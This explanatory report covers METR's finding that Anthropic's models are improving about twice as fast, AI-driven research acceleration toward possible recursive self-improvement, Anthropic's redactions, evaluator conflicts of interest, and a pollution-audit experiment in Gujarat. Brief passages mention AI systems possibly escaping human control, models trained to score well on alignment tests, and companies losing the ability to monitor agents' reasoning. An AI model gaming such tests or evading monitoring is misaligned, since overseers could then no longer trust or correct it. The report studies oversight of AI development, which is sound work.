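If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR therefore asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck such as a shortage of data or computing power would soon limit the speed-up. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report because it considered AI that fully automates research but not AI that greatly speeds up research before then.

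The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As usual, METR accepted free model use, mostly for analysing data, but no payment. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says the project began well before METR's embedding arrangement of 15 October and is separate from it.

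Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes METR's summary of what it saw (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors). Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently it trained its models, and figures for computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal surveys and documents about research that agents had done by themselves, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for the project, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up.

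Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive in a small number of cases, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR never tried the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. METR could ask Anthropic's staff about a surprising score, but it couldn't repeat the test that produced it.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

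METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR's result is also sensitive to assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Under different assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa.

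When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and some staff disagreed with the conclusion. Before seeing the internal evidence, METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and past progress had relied heavily on adding computing power.

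METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent. On the simplest reading of that figure, if the rate of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

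The 80 per cent figure is a guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5.

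METR gave the polls little weight. Even if the answers are accurate, someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and many of the extra experiments may fail.

METR says its estimate could be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates how much more useful the models have become. It says the estimate could also be too high because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

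### What the unreleased models added

Three of the models in METR's data, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026 and had not been released. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Outsiders have to use the release date, and by then the developer may already have used a model for months to help build its successor.

According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue, less worryingly, that Claude Mythos had been a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate.

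Scores from later models can distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in the rate of improvement. Suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year, and then one model scored 5 points above the trend. If that was a single jump, a model released six months later should still be about 5 points above the old trend. If the rate had doubled to 20 points a year, the later model should be about 10 points above it.

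The unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up only modestly, from about 1.7 (the figure in Anthropic's published account of its Haiku model) to about 1.9, but they gave METR much better grounds for thinking that the faster progress would continue.

METR followed up two weeks later with an analysis of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) drew on METR's own evaluations and found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Other evaluators can check this work much more easily than the Anthropic assessment because they can run their own tests on public models.

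### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen and METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and could say whether a finding depended significantly on redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

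The redactions matter most for METR's conclusion about bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in this conclusion, because it had changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it received more detailed information. Other experts might interpret that information differently, but the redactions prevent them from seeing it.

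METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". How much readers should change their minds therefore depends heavily on how good they think that judgement is. Suppose two readers each start with a 20 per cent chance that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, and METR then reports that it has. The first reader thinks METR would report a doubling 80 per cent of the time if it had happened and 20 per cent of the time if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, that reader should raise the chance to 50 per cent. The second reader trusts METR less, puts those figures at 60 and 40 per cent, and should raise the chance only to 27 per cent. If both could read the evidence, they wouldn't have to rely only on their opinion of METR.

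Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier work. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato explained that it had removed some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, details of a checklist OpenAI had completed and some background on an interim report. These redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. In its May 2026 report on four companies, METR said it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

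### Two versions of the August risk report

METR published a second document on 5 November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had read both the public version of Anthropic's August risk report and a private version.

In the public version, Anthropic said Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code it added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

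The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

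Anthropic's public statement that the figure was below two agreed with its central estimate, and Anthropic had some reason to stay below two because it believed the estimate was probably too high. But a reader told only that the figure is below two can't tell whether it is 1.2 or 1.97. The statement also omitted Anthropic's view that the figure might already be higher than two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

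The difference matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was not on the project, read the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

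Anyone outside Anthropic needed access to the private version to compare the two. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, but it let METR publish the criticism and enough of the private estimate to explain it.

### McCandlish's defence of the redactions

McCandlish responded the day METR published. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said METR had reached its conclusions completely independently and that many of them matched his own. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he thought it would be a mistake to reveal exactly what was driving the speed-up, because the information was commercially sensitive and because other developers could use it to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing.

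The argument about helping rivals is serious. METR had seen data on how Anthropic trained its models and which efficiency improvements had worked. A competitor with that information could avoid many failed experiments. An evaluator worried about the pace of AI development shouldn't want to publish details that could speed it up.

It is hard to believe that Anthropic was simply removing bad news, because it also let METR publish some unwelcome findings. One was that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast. This was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown, though Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which may have made the finding less awkward. Another was that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, which was awkward regardless of the share sale.

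But commercial secrecy and safety would justify many of the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which ones Anthropic would have made if it had no competitors. McCandlish's defence is also stronger for redacting the causes of the speed-up than for redacting its size. A rival who learned that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and exactly how METR had estimated this, would not necessarily learn how to do the same. Some detailed estimates may reveal a method or the amount of computing power behind it, but Anthropic would need to argue this for each one.

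Anthropic could also let more people see the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, though he accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full report. Alternatively, a second evaluator could review the same material, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. Either would increase the risk of a leak, but people other than METR's staff could then judge whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

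### Cotra's case for transparent evidence

Six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra argued for publishing much more of the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she worried that talk of verifying companies' safety claims was premature. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether they have trained their models to do well on those tests. Most of their claims are too vague for an evaluator to confirm or disprove.

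She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could decide for themselves what the evidence meant. She calls this "evidence transparency".

Cotra thinks durable safety will probably require technical standards for the whole industry, and that nobody can write good ones without knowing what companies now do and how well it works. Legal and social barriers make it difficult for competitors to share such details privately, so they learn mostly from each other's publications. Scientists outside the companies also need the evidence. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than employees from faster progress, so they might favour a different balance between safety and speed. Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the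 evaluators, making it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

Cotra's argument about competitors applies best to safeguards. If one company finds a better way to monitor its agents, everyone benefits when the others copy it. McCandlish worries about rivals copying a method for making models more capable. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material to protect intellectual property. But in a report on what speeds up AI research, those redactions could cover most of the interesting evidence.

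The argument about judging evaluators applies fully to METR's assessment because METR's own team disagreed about what the evidence meant. METR conceded that the report did not achieve evidence transparency.

A regulator could perhaps write standards using evidence that the public never sees. Cotra says people have tried private sharing between companies and found it very difficult, but a government with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't need companies to volunteer it. The government might still use the evidence poorly if independent scientists couldn't point out its mistakes.

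She offers METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack as a better example. METR withheld its prompts and code, but she thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. The evidence was mainly what agents had written and done, and much of it would have done little to help a company train a stronger model.

### Who controls the text

In early October, while METR was still working on its assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers its most important intellectual property can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. One contract Reuters saw could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

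Anthropic said that it had not sought control over publication in all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish. OpenAI said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

METR's November assessment shows the limits of such assurances. METR controlled its methods and conclusions and disclosed the redactions, but readers still couldn't see most of the best evidence. Even an evaluator with full control over its conclusions can have very little control over whether anyone else can check them.

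Anthropic's power was broadest over a smaller METR project that ended in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. METR had agreed to do the work before Anthropic announced the embedding arrangement, and expected different terms in future.

| Work | What the company may remove | What the evaluator tells readers |
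|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Any part, or the whole review | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR's embedded work at Anthropic | Only information in categories fixed in advance | What kind of information is missing, and whether METR thinks the redactions are justified |
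| Apollo Research's work at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in the misalignment review, but it redacted heavily in the acceleration assessment, where it had less formal power. The difference in subject matter probably explains much of this. For the misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the August risk report, whereas the acceleration team had seen detailed data about how Anthropic trains its models.

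The embedding terms are clearly better for METR on paper. It can now say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, whereas in November it relayed Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Whether readers of a similar assessment would see more of the evidence depends on how broad the agreed categories are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't share publicly. If the categories include those, Anthropic could remove much of the same evidence again.

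Evaluators also make changes that redaction notices don't cover. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood Research edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They disclosed this, stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But according to Reuters, they also said that concern about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote, edited and redacted.

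## How money, careers and goodwill tie AI evaluators to AI companies

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as its first independent evaluator, six days after Dario Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into the company. Accenture would send staff from Faculty, its specialist AI business, to test Anthropic's models. Anthropic would pay for the work, though it said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

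### Accenture's fee and its other business

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said it was funding the evaluator because no pooled or government fund existed yet. Researchers had proposed a common fund the year before, but waiting for one would have delayed the work.

Beyond the fee, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. They were already business partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group built around Claude and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, according to Anthropic (2025). By September 2026, Stanciuc notes, Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

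If a government paid for Accenture's evaluations, Accenture would still earn money by helping its clients adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was dangerous would make that harder. Pooled funding would remove the conflict of interest created by the evaluation fee but leave this one, which is probably larger.

Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). A big consulting firm could survive losing either client, whereas a small evaluator with one paying customer might not. In October, Anthropic said that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly pass that test, but a firm that doesn't need a client's money can still have a lot to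 gain from the client's success. The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on other significant business would rule out such a firm.

### METR's free models and its donors

METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models, for which they usually charge by the token, a small piece of text. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are these companies' main product, so an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth of them isn't financially independent, even if it refuses cash.

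METR could probably afford to pay for the models it uses, since the $400,000 of model use in its Hugging Face inquiry is small compared with the $71 million its donors had recently committed. But METR can't buy access to unreleased models, so the companies would still have leverage over it even if it paid for all its model use.

The donors METR lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and several pooled charitable funds. METR also lists the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR therefore already gets some of its money from the pooled and government sources that Anthropic recommends.

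David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to AFP, METR responded that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That rule and METR's ban on gifts from the companies' employees address part of Sacks's complaint, but they don't cover investors.

The argument about investors centres on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has paid for much of the nonprofit work on AI safety. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center when METR was still part of it. Gyges accepts that METR appears to have since mostly cut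 that tie, but points out that METR more recently received $10 million from a programme Coefficient had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

In September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass made a broader version of the argument in a post on X that drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described the post without verifying it. The evidence supports some links in the argument much better than others.

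| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit | Forbes reported this, and Moskovitz says their foundation holds all the shares, with "no personal benefit" |
| The stake pays for Coefficient's grants | Disputed: the couple fund Coefficient, but its chief executive says the shares did not literally go there |
| Coefficient's money reached METR through RAND | Gyges traces $10 million by this route |
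| Coefficient gave RAND the money so that it would reach METR | Gyges's guess, which Gyges admits is unprovable |
| The money makes METR gentler on Anthropic | An inference from the donors' interests |

Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation. If a damaging report cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, a stake of that size would lose more than $70 million, about as much as METR's donors committed in six months. But this would affect METR's work only if someone let METR know what the donor wanted, and METR cared more about that donor than about its reputation with all the others.

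Bass's version is also hard to test. In it, Anthropic benefits both from alarming stories about AI, which raise the value of its shares, and from an evaluator's favourable reviews. If alarming and reassuring reports would both help Anthropic, nothing METR could publish would count against the theory.

### Former colleagues and friends

METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges quotes this disclosure and compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant would generally have to stay off a client's audit if they had lived with or dated someone who worked there, and might have to if their manager had. In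 its disclosure, METR doesn't say whether any of its evaluators has a tie that close to a person they assess.

Past employment at an AI company can bias an evaluator for or against it. Someone who left on good terms may trust former colleagues too readily, while someone who left in protest, as Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, may be too ready to believe the worst. But former employees also know where a company keeps its records and which questions its staff would rather avoid. An evaluation organization that hired nobody from the industry would avoid these conflicts but would probably find less.

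In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an essay published on 28 November, Bak-Coleman (2026) focuses more on the whole network than on individuals, mapping connections between AI companies, wealthy donors, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and that has long funded research on AI risk. One example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, then worked at a university centre and at Longview Philanthropy, both linked to effective altruism. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

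In Bak-Coleman's summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman then asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" between them and their evaluators. The comparison suggests that putting a charity in the middle does not make evaluators independent.

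Bak-Coleman's evidence is about who has worked where and who has paid whom. It can't show that any of these connections ever changed a report, and in a field with perhaps a few hundred full-time staff, any map of connections would be dense. Bak-Coleman anticipates the first objection and says the argument is as much about whether the public can reasonably regard evaluators as legitimate as about actual influence. The connections are evidence about legitimacy even if they never changed a report.

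Even honest evaluators may all overlook the same danger, or all exaggerate it, if they learned the subject from the same people and take money from the same funds. Hiring a second evaluator from the network then provides less of an independent check than it seems to. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators in September, he cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

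### METR's test for conflicts

METR calls accurate and impartial assessments its "highest priority". Its policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. To decide how serious a conflict is, staff write down its full details and how the people involved contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" who read this would "have materially less trust in the assessment".

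This test is demanding because it depends on how a conflict looks from outside, so an evaluator can't pass it just by feeling unbiased. Bak-Coleman quotes it approvingly and argues that METR and its fellow evaluators fail it.

But METR's staff have to judge for themselves what a reasonable person would think. Someone who has spent years among AI safety researchers may imagine a reader who knows how small the field is and finds a former job at OpenAI unremarkable. Sacks evidently doesn't read METR's work that way. METR could reduce the problem by asking outsiders to apply the test, and Gyges suggests it hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

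The test also covers the staff working on a particular assessment. It can catch a single obvious conflict, such as the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. It is less suited to the pattern that worries Bak-Coleman, in which connections that seem minor individually look bad as a network.

### What METR gave up for good relations

METR's own account of its dealings with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is the clearest evidence that close ties to AI companies have affected an evaluator's work. In the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR acknowledged that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced the project in several ways.

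Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before it approved the release of its non-public information. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and mentioned them only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so companies had some interesting supporting details removed without the report noting it. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

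The silent exit could distort the overall picture even if every sentence in the report is accurate. Suppose half the companies that join such a project have a serious problem, and 40 per cent of those leave when they see the draft findings. Companies without a problem always stay. Of every ten companies that join, two leave, and three of the remaining eight have a serious problem. A reader who knows only about those eight would put the rate at 38 per cent instead of 50. METR named the four companies that took part, but readers wouldn't be told if a fifth company had joined and left.

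The omitted claims are harder to judge. Any careful writer would drop a claim that was both poorly supported and beside the point, so the omissions suggest bias only if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company. If it removed only unflattering claims, the report would lean slightly towards the companies, though by METR's description not on anything central.

METR says it stands by its conclusions despite all this. It also had more editorial freedom than in earlier projects. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, and METR showed them a draft only a week before planned publication, to notify them. METR made minor edits in response, to improve accuracy or add information.

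This admission deserves more weight than the arguments about donors, because METR had little reason to invent it and knew what it had left out. METR took no payment from the companies. It made these concessions because it needed the companies to take part, so finding it different donors would not have prevented them. Three months later, a similar worry influenced the Hugging Face report.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

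Embedded evaluators also depend on the goodwill of individual employees, who must be willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers who later accused it of retreating from its promise on evaluators. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

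Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had also worked on the inquiry, wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to an NPR report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In their joint letter, the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

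Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a public statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also says the breach was worse than the researchers' letter suggested, but gives no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

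These accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may well have dismissed Korbak over what he told METR, as he says, and may have done so because it believed he had revealed something confidential. They disagree about whether he had. Korbak also believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had been warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He inferred this second motive, whereas he heard the stated reason himself.

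METR knew what Korbak had said to it, but declined to comment to NPR. Confidentiality terms could explain its silence. METR was also weeks from signing a new agreement with OpenAI, so it had a reason to avoid a public argument about the company's personnel decisions. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more, and that uncertainty is a drawback of METR's relationship with OpenAI.

The three researchers warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI was right about every policy violation. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so the easiest course is to have fewer of them. OpenAI could have reduced the damage, without discussing the individual cases, by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

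### SecureBio's rules and the limits of disclosure

SecureBio manages its ties to companies with published principles that build on the AEF-1 standard. Unlike METR, it sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment, and every public report discloses whether the company did. It accepts no funding that depends on the results and gives no developer financial or organisational control over its work. Developers see its reports before publication to identify confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that the company can't quote its findings out of context.

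Some of the principles limit how much SecureBio has to trust a developer, and would work equally well if the company were hostile. SecureBio keeps a set of test questions that no outside organisation sees, and regularly compares models' scores on this set with their scores on its other questions. A model that does much better on the questions outsiders have seen may have learned them in training. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, which makes it harder to train a model to pass particular questions.

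But an evaluator's principles don't bind the company it evaluates. SecureBio can refuse to let Anthropic rewrite an unfavourable finding, but while it is in Anthropic's lowest tier, it can't promise that readers will see the finding. No conflict-of-interest form would remove SecureBio's incentive to earn a higher tier, either.

Disclosure works best for a specific tie that readers can weigh, such as a fee, a shareholding or a pending job offer. It can also lead an evaluator to avoid the tie, because an organisation that would have to state at the top of its report that its lead author owns shares in the company will probably choose another lead author. When someone owns shares in the company or is discussing a job there, keeping them off the assessment is better than disclosing the tie, because readers then don't have to guess how much it mattered.

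Disclosure helps much less with friendship and shared beliefs. A reader who learns that some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees still doesn't know how much to discount a reassuring finding.

Disclosure helps least with findings that are never published. METR's admission about unflattering claims was unusually candid, but readers can't weigh claims they haven't seen, or even tell how many METR left out. METR could fix part of this with little effort by publishing how many companies began an assessment and how many finished, without naming those that left, and by keeping a count of the redactions it chose not to contest. Companies would have to accept those terms before joining, and some might decline.

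## What closeness did to auditors and inspectors in other industries

Accountants, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have worked close to the companies they check for decades. Their record can help show whether closeness biases judgement and which rules prevent it. Much of the evidence comes from inquiries into disasters, but those inquiries can't show how often similar arrangements worked well. The best evidence is a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India.

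### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

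The system had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about $800. At those prices an honest auditor would usually lose money, and many auditors seem to have skipped some measurements.

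The researchers worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. They put 233 factories, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
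2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

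Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not know they might be checked. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these factories as within the legal limit, including 73 per cent that were just inside it, at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. The auditors apparently invented figures that complied with the law but were not low enough to look odd.

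Under the old system, about 29 per cent of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some false reporting remained, as auditors still put 39 per cent of factories just inside the limit for particles, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' checks.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference. The difference falls to 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest 1 per cent of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

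Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

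### Which changes made the auditors more honest

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and a given firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system.

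Under random assignment, a factory could not replace a harsh auditor, and an auditor gained nothing from a reputation for leniency. The flat fee did not depend on the result, and it covered the cost of real measurements. An auditor could still have invented the readings and kept the larger fee, or taken a bribe from the factory, but the re-checks made this risky. If the colleges picked each visit independently with a probability of one in five, an auditor who invented readings on ten visits had an 89 per cent chance of at least one re-check (1 − 0.8^10).

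The accuracy bonus probably helped too. When it began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that the re-checks helped, since auditors under the old system reported more accurately when the colleges had recently checked one of their factories.

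Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Re-checks would have done much less if factories had still chosen their auditors, because lenient auditors would still have won more business. Higher pay without re-checks would probably have achieved little. The proposal to pay AI evaluators from a common fund would copy Gujarat's central payment and take the choice of evaluator away from the company, but someone would also need to repeat part of the evaluators' work to check it.

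Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial, whatever the rules. Gujarat's auditors became much more honest within two years, which counts against the strongest version of this view. But they spent only about three days a year at each factory, while METR's researchers at Anthropic have far more time to make friends and absorb the company's assumptions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about the effects of money and the power to choose an auditor, but weak evidence about the effects of friendship.

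According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits whom. Factories pay for these audits at a fixed price. The state evidently thinks a company can pay for an audit without controlling it, but the experiment didn't test this, because it paid auditors from a central fund. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that over a longer period auditors might collude with the people who re-check their work.

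### Arthur Andersen and Enron

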